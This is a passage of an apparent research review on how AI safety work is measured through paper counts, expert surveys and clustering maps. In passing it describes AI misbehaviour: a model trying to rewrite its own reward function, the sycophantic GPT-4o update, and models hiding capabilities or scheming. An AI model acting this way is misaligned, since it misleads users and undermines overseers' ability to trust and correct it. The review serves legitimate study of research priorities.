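Suppose a paper has five authors. Two work at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at the University of Toronto. The fifth lists both Oxford and Google DeepMind, and is assigned to Google DeepMind because Strauss and colleagues gave priority to the 11 institutions in their study. OpenAI then gets 2/5 of the paper, Google DeepMind and Stanford get 1/5 each, and Toronto's share is not counted. The paper adds 0.6 to the corporate total and 0.2 to the academic total. If its abstract mentions misinformation, it adds the same fractions to the counts for that subject. If it has 100 citations, the companies get 60 and the universities get 20.

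The method gives companies some credit for research led by university authors, which the IAPS map mostly left out. It also prevents a company from getting full credit for a paper because one employee contributed. But it treats all authors as equal, whether they led the project or helped with one experiment, and it makes the counts harder to interpret. A count of eight corporate papers on misinformation could mean eight papers written entirely by company staff, or 16 with half their authors at companies.

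After this adjustment, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities had 3,578, but the companies' papers had more citations, about 120,000 against 79,000. Citation totals can depend heavily on a few papers, however, and Strauss and colleagues say in a footnote that they seem to have omitted one of the most important, OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. They had only an earlier version, with no citation data. Including those citations would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700 and strengthen their finding that companies' influence is greatest in alignment and testing, but it would hardly change any count of papers.

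### Eight keyword searches

Strauss and colleagues got their headline result by searching the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety. The last column below gives the percentage of each row's papers that they had classed as safety research.

| Area | Some of the keywords | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 | 9 | 26% |
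| Misinformation | misinformation, disinformation, spam, phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors, factual error | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits, testing standards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behavioral | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive, reward-hacking | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial | advertisements, marketing, hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
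| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution, dataset licensing | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The rows add up to 220 academic and 70 corporate papers. Strauss and colleagues give totals of 217 and 67, perhaps because a few papers matched more than one search.

The raw counts exaggerate the differences between the two groups because the universities published more than twice as many papers. Even as a share of each group's papers, misinformation received less attention from companies (0.5%) than from universities (1.5%), and the medical row shows a similar difference. But the behavioral row makes up about 0.4% of both groups' papers, and the accuracy row makes up 1.6% of the companies' papers and only 0.8% of the universities'. Companies have a commercial reason to study hallucinations, since customers want accurate products. The table is therefore better evidence that companies neglect particular subjects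 than that they neglect all of them.

### What the 4% is a share of

The headline figure for companies is 4.4%, or 67 of 1,527 papers. For universities, it is 6.1%, or 217 of 3,578. Only 255 of the corporate papers are about safety and reliability. The other 1,272 cover everything else that companies study in generative AI, such as how to make models faster or more capable, so a low share of the total doesn't show how safety researchers divide their time.

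The group's summary for a wider audience, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), confuses the two totals. It claims that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs address only pre-deployment concerns, and that the other 4% address risks such as persuasion, misinformation and medical harm. The data do not support this. If the percentages in the last column of the table hold for companies alone, about 32 of the 70 corporate papers were safety research. That would be about 12% of the 255 corporate safety papers, not 4%.

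The keywords identify a paper's subject, not its setting, so even 12% would not be the share of safety research that looks at deployed products. A laboratory test for hallucinations matches the accuracy search without involving any customers, while a study of how programmers use an AI assistant at work might contain none of the keywords. Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to examine the papers on testing and evaluation, one of the companies' two largest categories. The models classified roughly 15–35% of these papers as dealing substantively with issues after deployment, though they left many unclassified. That range is hard to reconcile with the claim that 96% of safety outputs stop before deployment.

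### What the keywords let in and leave out

The last column of the table shows that more than four-fifths of the finance papers were not safety research. A paper on using a language model to analyse financial news would match the search even if it contained nothing about what could go wrong. Such a paper addresses a high-risk context only in that it is about using AI there. The finance row therefore probably overstates the amount of work on financial harms.

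Other rows probably undercount papers. The published keywords for medicine include "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient" or "diagnosis", so the search could easily miss a paper on misdiagnosis. There is also no row for bias, although Strauss and colleagues describe bias as a deployment-stage problem and consider research on it essential. A study of racial bias in hiring would count because of the word "hiring", but one on school grading might not.

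The behavioral row groups sycophancy and persuasion, which concern a model's effect on its users, with reward hacking, which can happen in a simulated game with no users. The instructions for the language model placed reward hacking under pre-deployment alignment, so the same research counts as pre-deployment work in one part of the study and as a neglected deployment risk in another. The row has only six corporate papers, so removing two on reward hacking would cut the count by a third.

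Strauss and colleagues also report that none of the behavioral papers cover addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. This may be partly an artifact of the published keywords, which include "addictive" but no terms for companionship, attachment or emotional dependence. A paper on those subjects would be counted in the behavioral row only if it happened to use one of the other keywords.

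Even an accurate count of papers might not reveal what is missing, as a recent failure at OpenAI shows. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, and users complained that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI explained that it was researching related issues, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of its deployment process. That process also had no specific test for sycophancy. Researchers at Anthropic had already published several papers on sycophancy. More papers might have helped, but OpenAI's immediate problem was that it had not turned existing research into a routine test.

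The AI Disclosures Project attributes the episode to commercial pressure. It also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought OpenAI had made an honest technical mistake and was not trying to keep users hooked. The two explanations can both be true, since a company in a hurry can make honest mistakes.

### Two lists of risks

The IAPS map found no company papers on controlling untrusted AIs and very few on power-seeking or model organisms of misalignment. Strauss and colleagues found little on misinformation, addiction or medical harm. Each result depends partly on which risks the researchers put on their list and how finely they divided them.

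| Subject | IAPS map | Strauss study |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking by AI systems | Its own category | Part of alignment |
| Sycophancy | Part of honest AI | Risks after deployment, and the behavioral search |
| Removing personal data from a model | Out of scope | Privacy and security |
| Tests for stereotypes in a model's answers | Out of scope | Ethics and bias |
| Use of AI in medicine and finance | No category | Two of the eight searches |

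The Strauss study puts power-seeking and deception in the same category as everyday training to make models helpful. That category is large, so its total would not reveal a shortage of research on power-seeking. Delaney and colleagues used a narrower count that left out company research on making a model forget data about individuals. They called this research valuable but excluded it because it had less to do with large-scale risks.

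*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which reports an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, even supports both lists. Delaney and colleagues discuss the experiment under power-seeking, while Strauss and colleagues list the paper under sycophancy, a fault in products people already use.

The researchers disagree about which risks should come first. Delaney and colleagues start from the concern of governments, companies and civil society that advanced AI could cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They describe research on deployed systems as potentially valuable but outside their scope. On this view, waiting for evidence of harm is dangerous because a bad enough accident might leave no chance to learn from it.

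Strauss and colleagues start from harms for which there is already evidence. They consider lawsuits a useful guide to what safety researchers should study, and cite cases over copyright, invented legal citations and chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. One advantage of using lawsuits is that people outside the research field have identified the problems. But lawsuits come after the harm, and only where a victim can identify and sue a defendant, so a list based on them would omit any disaster that has not yet happened, however likely.

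Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial pressure and concern about existential risk for drawing companies away from deployment harms. The IAPS counts fit the commercial explanation better. The largest category was research on human feedback, which made chatbots more helpful. If fear of an AI takeover had determined what companies studied, one would expect more papers on control and power-seeking. The high count for interpretability is harder to explain by profit alone, and concern about future systems probably influenced some of the companies' choices.

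Other evidence suggests that the two gaps coexist. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI research treats harms to Black communities, classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability, red-teaming and training for alignment made up 72% of them. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks together accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Only 0.8% of the safety papers used evidence from deployed systems. Most safety papers address neither gap, so more research on one would not require less on the other.

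*Whose Safety?* also counted 4,226 papers on AI ethics, which used evidence from people and deployed systems much more often than the safety papers did. Some of the work that seems to be missing from safety research is therefore being done under the name of AI ethics. In the peer-reviewed version, published in *IEEE Access* in 2026, Strauss and colleagues relabeled the same 1,178 papers from "safety and reliability" to "risk and reliability".

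A low count of papers on deployment may also need a different remedy from a low count of papers on control. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and Strauss and colleagues argue that fear of lawsuits discourages them from sharing these records. University researchers may therefore write few papers on deployed systems because they cannot get the data, even if they consider the problem important. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers limited access to usage logs and auditors broader access, with legal protection for those who take part. Without such access, extra grants for universities might produce more laboratory tests but leave the effects on users unstudied.

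## Asking experts to rate a fixed list: the IAPS survey

Delaney and colleagues and Strauss and colleagues disagreed about which risks matter most, and counting more papers could not have settled that. In May 2025, IAPS, which had also published the map of company papers, released *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). The survey divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas and asked 53 experts how important and how tractable each one was. Its results include estimates of importance and tractability, which counts of papers and staff leave out, but no count of the work already under way.

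### Where the 105 sub-areas came from

The starting list came mainly from *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), which describes 18 challenges and poses over 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a graduate thesis. Anwar and colleagues prioritized challenges that were "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)", ready for research and relevant to current or forthcoming language models. These criteria are sensible for helping new researchers find a project but less suitable for finding neglected problems, because a problem that nobody has worked on is likely to look speculative.

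O'Brien and colleagues kept only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, such as the hardware it runs on, which removed most of what Anwar and colleagues had written about jobs, inequality and governance. They added other subjects, including robotics and whole-brain emulation (reproducing a brain's functions in a computer). In late 2024 they consulted about 15 experts, who suggested additions, removals and changes. O'Brien and colleagues made the final choices themselves and acknowledge that this may have biased the list.

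The result was 20 categories with three to seven sub-areas each. Some sub-areas are problems and others are methods, which affects how to interpret the ratings. All five sub-areas under scalable oversight are methods, such as debate and training with feedback from other AI systems. Debate ranked highest of the five, but only 32nd overall. An expert who considered scalable oversight vital but doubted all five methods could have rated each of them low, and the list had no sub-area for the problem itself.

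### From ratings to a ranking

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, of whom 53, or about 10%, rated at least one sub-area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose one or more categories that matched their expertise. For each sub-area, they read a short description and gave their agreement with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the sub-area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
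- Tractability: about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

They could also answer "don't know" or skip a sub-area. In total they made 546 assessments, an average of 10.3 per respondent and 5.2 per sub-area. (O'Brien and colleagues give 5.2 as the average per respondent, apparently by mistake.)

The ranking uses what they call a promise score:

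promise score = mean importance × mean tractability.

The highest possible score is 25. The table shows some of the results, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for knowledge useful in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
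| 3 | Tests of whether models scheme, deceive or persuade people, or recognise their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 44 | Access control for model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
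| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

For the top row, three people rated importance, and all three must have answered 5 to produce a mean of 5.00. Four people rated tractability, and their answers must add up to 17 to produce a mean of 4.25, for example 5, 4, 4 and 4. The score is 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25.

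If one of the three had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the score would have been 19.83 and the sub-area would have come third. If that answer had been "neutral", it would have come sixth. If one of the three had not responded, it would have had no rank, because O'Brien and colleagues left out every sub-area with fewer than three ratings on either question. The score of the sixth-ranked sub-area depends far less on any single answer. Lowering one of its 16 importance ratings by a point would reduce its score by less than 0.3.

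The sub-areas ranked second, third and fifth were all tests in specific domains, and none had more than four ratings. Since respondents chose whole categories, the same few people probably rated all three. The bottom three sub-areas, all in the theory of deep learning, had three ratings each. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional, and that caution applies most to the ranks at both ends of the table.

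Different people also rated different subjects, so a sub-area could rank high because its raters were generous. The deep-learning theory ratings are evidence that specialists don't always favour their own field. The people who chose that category presumably knew the subject, but the average importance ratings in it ranged from only 2.00 to 2.67.

An average can also hide serious disagreement. Experts disagreed most about verifiable and robust AI architectures, a sub-area that includes the kind of guaranteed-safe system Dalrymple proposes. The standard deviation of their ratings was about 1.6 points for importance and 1.7 for tractability, which is very large for a five-point scale. Some experts evidently thought the work highly promising, and others thought it close to useless. A funder who saw only its rank of 45 would think most experts considered it mediocre.

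The list of the 15 most promising sub-areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues meant to include only those with an average of at least 4 on both questions. Exactly 15 sub-areas qualify, but the published list is the top 15 by score. It includes two whose tractability is too low and omits two that qualify. One omission is pluralistic value alignment, which tries to make AI systems accommodate several sets of values.

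### Why a high score does not establish neglect

Cotton-Barratt's tractability factor assumes a proportional increase in work, and his formula accounts for crowding separately. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked about a fixed sum. Ten million dollars would double the research on a problem that had received $10 million, but would increase it by only a tenth on one that had received $100 million. A careful respondent would already have considered existing work, so dividing the promise score by an effort count would count crowding twice.

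If experts answered perfectly, the score could thus come close to measuring what extra money would achieve, and a problem where extra money achieved unusually much would be neglected. The actual answers are much cruder, partly because respondents saw no figures on existing spending. An expert could honestly agree that $10 million would bring "significant, measurable advancements" to almost any subject, even one that was already well funded. The scale also records how strongly experts agree with a statement, not how much progress or harm they expect. Someone sure that a line of research would prevent an accident with 200 deaths should answer 5 for importance, and so should someone sure that it would prevent human extinction.

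The threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion limits what the survey can contribute to the dispute between Delaney and colleagues and Strauss and colleagues. It excludes many of the individual injuries behind the lawsuits that Strauss and colleagues cite. Above the threshold, the survey doesn't distinguish a serious industrial accident from a global catastrophe.

The choice of $10 million over two years matters just as much. Access control for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) tied for third place on importance but came 44th overall, because few respondents thought this sum would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues list it among several subjects that may need larger and longer programmes, along with secure supply chains and "eliciting latent knowledge" (recovering information that a model has learned but that is missing from its answers). If they had asked about $100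 million over ten years, these subjects might have ranked much higher.

IAPS's web summary, *Expert Survey*, nevertheless describes tests for dangerous capabilities, scalable oversight tools and some multi-agent research as "currently undercapitalized relative to risk". For the capability tests, the survey's direct evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured them wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. Researchers in a well-funded field might also name this as their main obstacle.

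McAleese's tally and the IAPS map both point to a substantial amount of work on tests, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves mention $25 million in Open Philanthropy grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. Tests could still deserve more than they get. Showing this would require counting the work on each sub-area and comparing it with a justified share, but the existing counts are too coarse. McAleese has one category for evals, while O'Brien and colleagues divide their two evaluation categories into nine sub-areas.

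For hidden capabilities, O'Brien and colleagues offer a better argument. A model that appears less capable than it is could help a company meet regulatory standards, so companies have a reason to invest too little in finding hidden abilities. O'Brien and colleagues add that Anthropic and others have done some of this research anyway. Like the incentives in the IAPS map, this argument makes a shortage plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

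### The 29 sub-areas without a score

O'Brien and colleagues could not rank 29 of the 105 sub-areas because too few people had rated them:

| Category | Without a score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 6 of 6 | Detecting bias; fairness across languages and cultures |
| Ethics | 5 of 5 | Mitigating harmful outputs; consistent ethical behaviour over time |
| Privacy | 5 of 5 | Inferring sensitive facts from harmless data |
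| Accountability | 4 of 4 | Auditing; preventing concentration of power |
| Systems other than language models | 4 of 4 | Robotics; attacks on image recognition; whole-brain emulation |
| In-context learning, reasoning and scaling | 4 of 7 | How models learn from examples in a prompt |
| Tests in specific domains | 1 of 4 | Tests of how well AI systems can do AI research |

These gaps are not a reliable sign of neglect, because a subject with no raters can still have many researchers. For example, the description of "Mitigating harmful outputs" includes red-teaming, which had one of the highest counts in the *Shallow Review*, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which had one of the highest in the IAPS map. The sub-area probably went without a score because O'Brien and colleagues had put it under ethics, a category that few alignment researchers would have chosen as their expertise.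 The missing score is a false zero, like the one that results when a search misses a paper because of its title.

Fairness, ethics and privacy are also active research subjects. *Whose Safety?* counted nearly twice as many papers on AI ethics as on AI safety. Researchers in these fields may have had less reason to answer a survey that was introduced as being about "AI assurance and reliability" and whose definition of importance began at 100 deaths. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many machine learning academics among their respondents may have favoured popular topics in their own field.

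The recruitment method could also have created gaps. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had chosen as examples of each sub-area, then added experts from further searches and recommendations. A subject with hardly any papers would have few authors to invite, so the method could miss raters for the most neglected subjects. However, the team reports spreading its invitations roughly evenly across the categories, so a shortage of invitations is unlikely to explain the loss of whole categories such as fairness.

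In February 2025, the IAPS survey contacted 45 more experts in categories with few responses. At the survey's overall response rate, about five of them would have responded, too few to fill five empty categories.

Some gaps could have arisen by chance. With an average of 5.2 assessments per sub-area, about two of the 20 categories would have had fewer than three raters if respondents had chosen categories at random. Five categories had fewer than three, which suggests that chance explains only part of the pattern. The 29 sub-areas without scores did receive some ratings. The 76 with scores account for at least 505 of the 546 assessments, which leaves about 40 for the other 29, or between one and two each on average.

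Low response therefore best explains most of the gaps, though a few may also reflect real neglect. For example, the category for systems other than language models includes attacks on image recognition, an old subject that *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes as part of the field's early work. It also includes whole-brain emulation, on which very few people may work. Both have the same blank result. Telling them apart would require knowing how many qualified people exist for each sub-area, how many received an invitation and how many answered "don't know".

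A missing score isn't evidence of low importance either. Tests of automated AI research received too few ratings to get a score. The other three sub-areas in that category each had three or four ratings, so one or two more answers might have been enough. By 2026, Casper and Mindermann had listed ways to measure the automation of AI research among the priorities for keeping control of advanced AI systems.

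### Research directions that were not on the list

After each category, respondents could name important sub-areas missing from the list. They suggested 16 further research directions, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the list had not covered all active technical research. Adding the 16 would extend it to 121, so the original list included at most 87% of the directions known by the end of the survey. O'Brien and colleagues do not say what the 16 were. If they had recorded how many people suggested each one, they could have used the repeats to help estimate how many directions were still missing.

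The list probably omits more than the 16 suggestions indicate. Respondents saw the question only for categories they had chosen, so the five categories with too few raters had little chance to gain new entries. People are also more likely to suggest research that somebody already does than a problem that nobody has studied.

Other lists may not provide an independent check on this one, because experts often build new lists from old ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its organisers drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other sources, including Anwar and colleagues, and revised it after comments from the participants. Three of the people who led this work, Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Casper and Tegan Maharaj, had also co-authored the paper by Anwar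 and colleagues. If the Singapore document and the IAPS survey both include or both omit a subject, the reason may simply be that they drew on the same source.

The Singapore document describes research areas on which participants broadly agreed, without ranking them or counting the work on each. This avoids the false precision of calling one area the most important on the basis of three ratings, but it gives little help to a funder who has to choose among them. Seeking broad agreement may also exclude ideas that a minority considers essential, whereas O'Brien and colleagues at least report where their respondents disagreed.

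The 2026 edition has no scores either, but it selects priorities for each policy area and sometimes explains what is holding back progress. On child safety and sexual abuse images, Casper and Mindermann consider the science fairly mature and blame slow standardisation and adoption for holding back progress. A problem can therefore be urgent even when more research is not the main thing needed.

### Newer surveys

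The IAPS answers are now at least 18 months old. When O'Brien and colleagues published the survey, they noted that new challenges, such as those from reasoning models, had already appeared. They hoped to create a continuously updated version. Two surveys from 2026 add to parts of their work.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts, five times as many as the IAPS survey. The experts rated the severity of risks, who was vulnerable and who bore responsibility, but not how well any research might reduce the risks. The results could help weight problems by importance, but tractability would still need to be estimated. The importance weight for misalignment would also be uncertain, because experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record.

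Gekker and colleagues come closer to measuring neglect, but for AI security, which overlaps with alignment mainly in research on containing AI agents. They began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met at a workshop, added ideas and rated each project's importance, so most projects had the same raters. Seven more experts judged how much effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched for existing work on each project, counting only efforts large enough to make substantial progress.

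Gekker and colleagues combined the importance ratings, the effort ratings and the count of existing work into a measure of cost-effectiveness. Only two priorities are in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness: sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies ranked first for importance, and confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, ranked fourth, but neither is among the ten most cost-effective. The IAPS respondents had likewise rated confidential computing much higher for importance (4.57) than for tractability (3.43).

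The count of existing work fills the main gap in the IAPS survey, but it has weaknesses. It can give a large government programme and a small company project the same weight, and the researchers could have missed secret or unpublished work, which is common in security. Gekker and two co-authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and standards for such testing came second for cost-effectiveness. They disclose this conflict, and RAND, the research institute that took part in the study, had independent reviewers look for signs of bias.

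## Maps built from the text of papers

O'Brien and colleagues had to list their 105 sub-areas before anyone could rate them. Other researchers start with a large collection of papers, use an algorithm to sort it into groups, and then decide what each group is about. The resulting map depends on which papers they collect and how they set up the algorithm, rather than on one person's list of problems.

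### From papers to groups

The algorithm needs a measure of how similar two papers are. Some measures use citations. For example, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) uses bibliographic coupling, which treats papers as related if they cite the same earlier work.

Others use the text. SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers, turns a title and abstract into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. As *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023) explains, SPECTER's training gives papers with a citation link more similar vectors than papers without one. Take a paper *P*, a paper *C* that it cites and a paper *U* that it doesn't. Training reduces the quantity

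loss = max(0, *d*(*P*, *C*) − *d*(*P*, *U*) + *m*),

where *d* is the distance between two vectors and *m* is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once *P* is closer to *C* than to *U* by at least *m*. A SPECTER map therefore partly reflects citation habits. If two communities study the same problem in different vocabularies and never cite each other, their papers may end up far apart.

A common way to group the vectors is *k*-means. The researcher picks a number *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the vectors. It assigns every paper to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The result has *k* groups even if the field has more or fewer subjects.

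HDBSCAN, another algorithm, groups papers in crowded regions and leaves the rest ungrouped. *Drift Inspector* (2026) used it on individual claims from research papers, and about 36% of the claims fitted no group. Forcing them into the nearest group would have made the groups less distinct.

HDBSCAN doesn't need a value for *k*, but it needs a minimum group size. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on AI bias, set the minimum at 20, so a subject with 19 papers could not have formed a group. The algorithm found four groups, although the researchers had divided the papers into five domains by hand.

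The same study used silhouette scores to compare three language models for making the vectors. For each paper, let *a* be its average distance to the other papers in its group and *b* its average distance to the papers in the nearest other group. The paper's score is (*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*), which is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart. The best model averaged 0.26 and the other two 0.21.

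Groups with a good silhouette score can still differ from the subjects that specialists recognize. *A Semantic Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) compared k-means groups with a standard OECD classification of research fields, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Groups based on SPECTER scored 0.195 and groups based on word counts scored 0.123, so neither set came close to matching the OECD fields.

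### How search terms affect the map

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used a map from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The map groups papers from all of science into clusters by citation. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability, and reward learning (in which an AI system learns what its goal should be).

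They began with a list of keywords from three overviews of AI safety. In 42 clusters, at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. They then read a random sample of abstracts from each of the 13 and discarded clusters in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers:

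| Subject | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500 to 2,900 |

The last column shows each cluster's size multiplied by its estimated share of relevant papers. Reward learning has a range because the study gives two different estimates for two of its clusters.

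The largest robustness cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Toner and Acharya suggested that the prestige of this topic might have led researchers to neglect related problems. But their keyword list included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" and left out "distributional shift" (a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on) because the term is common throughout machine learning. A cluster on distributional shift could have passed the 5% test only if enough of its papers used other words on the list. The search would therefore have favoured adversarial examples even if researchers had studied both subjects equally.

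The keywords for reward learning included "corrigibility" (whether people can correct an AI system) and "wireheading" (a system tampering with its own reward), but all three clusters for the subject were about robots that learn from or work with people. The 5% test makes small topics hard to find, because 30 papers on corrigibility in a cluster of 1,000 would make up only 3% of it. There is also no standard threshold. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a search of the same map for research on trustworthy AI that used a threshold of 25%.

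Toner and Acharya also came across a cluster of 1,268 papers and books on the future of AI. It included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned philosophical worries about AI into technical problems. This may be the cluster most relevant to alignment, but it appears only in an appendix because fewer than half of its papers were about AI, too few for the main search.

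Search terms had a similar effect on a later review. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that contained a term for AI, a term beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search, which closed in November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after screening.

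A graph of terms that occur together in titles and abstracts had four clusters:

- human and social concerns, such as trust and accountability;
- safe reinforcement learning;
- supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples;
- adversarial attacks and defences.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also read the papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers in data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which included corrigibility, wireheading and existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering work on safety.

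That conclusion is partly a result of how the search was done. "Robust" often describes methods that cope with noisy data, so the query would return many papers about those methods. Alignment researchers also often publish outside the databases. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey named the Alignment Forum as their main place to share research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out forums and most preprints. The low rank of undesirable behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the subject is neglected.

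### How many groups to make

Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, avoided some of these problems by collecting work that was already about alignment. They turned the texts into vectors with SPECTER, reduced the number of dimensions with UMAP, and used k-means to sort the results into five groups. After looking at the contents, they named the groups agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They concede that the number of groups is partly subjective.

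*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a summary of the project, describes the method as comparatively unbiased. It proposes comparing the map with experts' overviews of the field, because differences between the two could help funders identify neglected areas. The idea is reasonable, but a map with five groups is too coarse for it. An expert's overview might list scalable oversight, debate and corrigibility separately, but none of them would have its own group on the map, even if each had dozens of papers.

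A common complaint is that these maps are too coarse. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used two popular mapping tools to help build its categories, but found the maps too general for detailed analysis without further reading. The Shallow Review also got poor results from clustering.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise alignment research that their collection had missed. It would rank a randomly chosen relevant article above a randomly chosen irrelevant one three times out of four (an AUC of 0.75). This could reduce the number of false zeros. But because the classifier learned from existing alignment research, it is likely to do worst on subjects unlike anything in the collection.

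### Classifiers with categories set in advance

Newer studies often use a classifier for the whole count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, trained one using its own broad definition of AI safety. CSET staff labelled a set of articles as safety research or not, and ETO used these labels to test simple rules, such as whether an article contains a keyword. It kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article, applied them to many more articles, and trained the classifier on the results.

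ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. Toner and Acharya had estimated less than 1% from their eight clusters. ETO's definition also includes bias, user training and much of human-computer interaction, so the higher figure doesn't show that alignment receives more work than they thought.

ETO's exclusions matter more for measuring neglect. ETO excludes research agendas and is less likely to count a paper whose main contribution is to reframe a problem or define questions for future research. The first paper to describe an unstudied problem may well be of this kind.

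Revisions to the data can also look like trends. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* puts American authors' share of articles at 40% for 2017–2022. ETO's *AI safety* page gives 30% for 2018–2023 and 21% for 2019–2024. The last two figures imply a drop from about 13,500 American articles to 11,829. Because the two periods share five years, American output in 2024 would have to be far below its 2018 level, but ETO reports that it grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes to the data or the classifier. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of authors' employers.

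CSET's map also changes. Before Toner and Acharya had published, a major update in August 2021 replaced all eight of their clusters, so they could offer only the closest matches in the new version.

A language model can sort papers into finer categories. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. The model classified 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety and assigned each to one of 17 subjects. Interpretability had 657 papers and scalable oversight had 164. Control had nine, model organisms of misalignment had five, and AI welfare had two.

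Like the IAPS map, this method can produce a count of zero, but its low counts still need checking. The Shallow Review lists 22 outputs on control for a single year, though not all are papers. The method may undercount work on control because much safety research never goes to a conference, and some relevant papers may be among the 53 counted under monitoring.

The post also supports the commenters who thought that McAleese's tally missed researchers outside safety organisations. Of 954 safety papers from 2026, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations, which is too few to change this conclusion.

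In such studies, a subject's share of papers can fall even if the number of papers on it doesn't, because the total is growing quickly. *Whose Safety?* reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The percentages for 2020 are consistent with a total of 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations. If there were 1,000 safety papers in 2025, 0.6% would also be six papers. Agent foundations may have become more neglected relative to other subjects, but the fall in its share does not show that researchers abandoned it.

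### Small topics and absent ones

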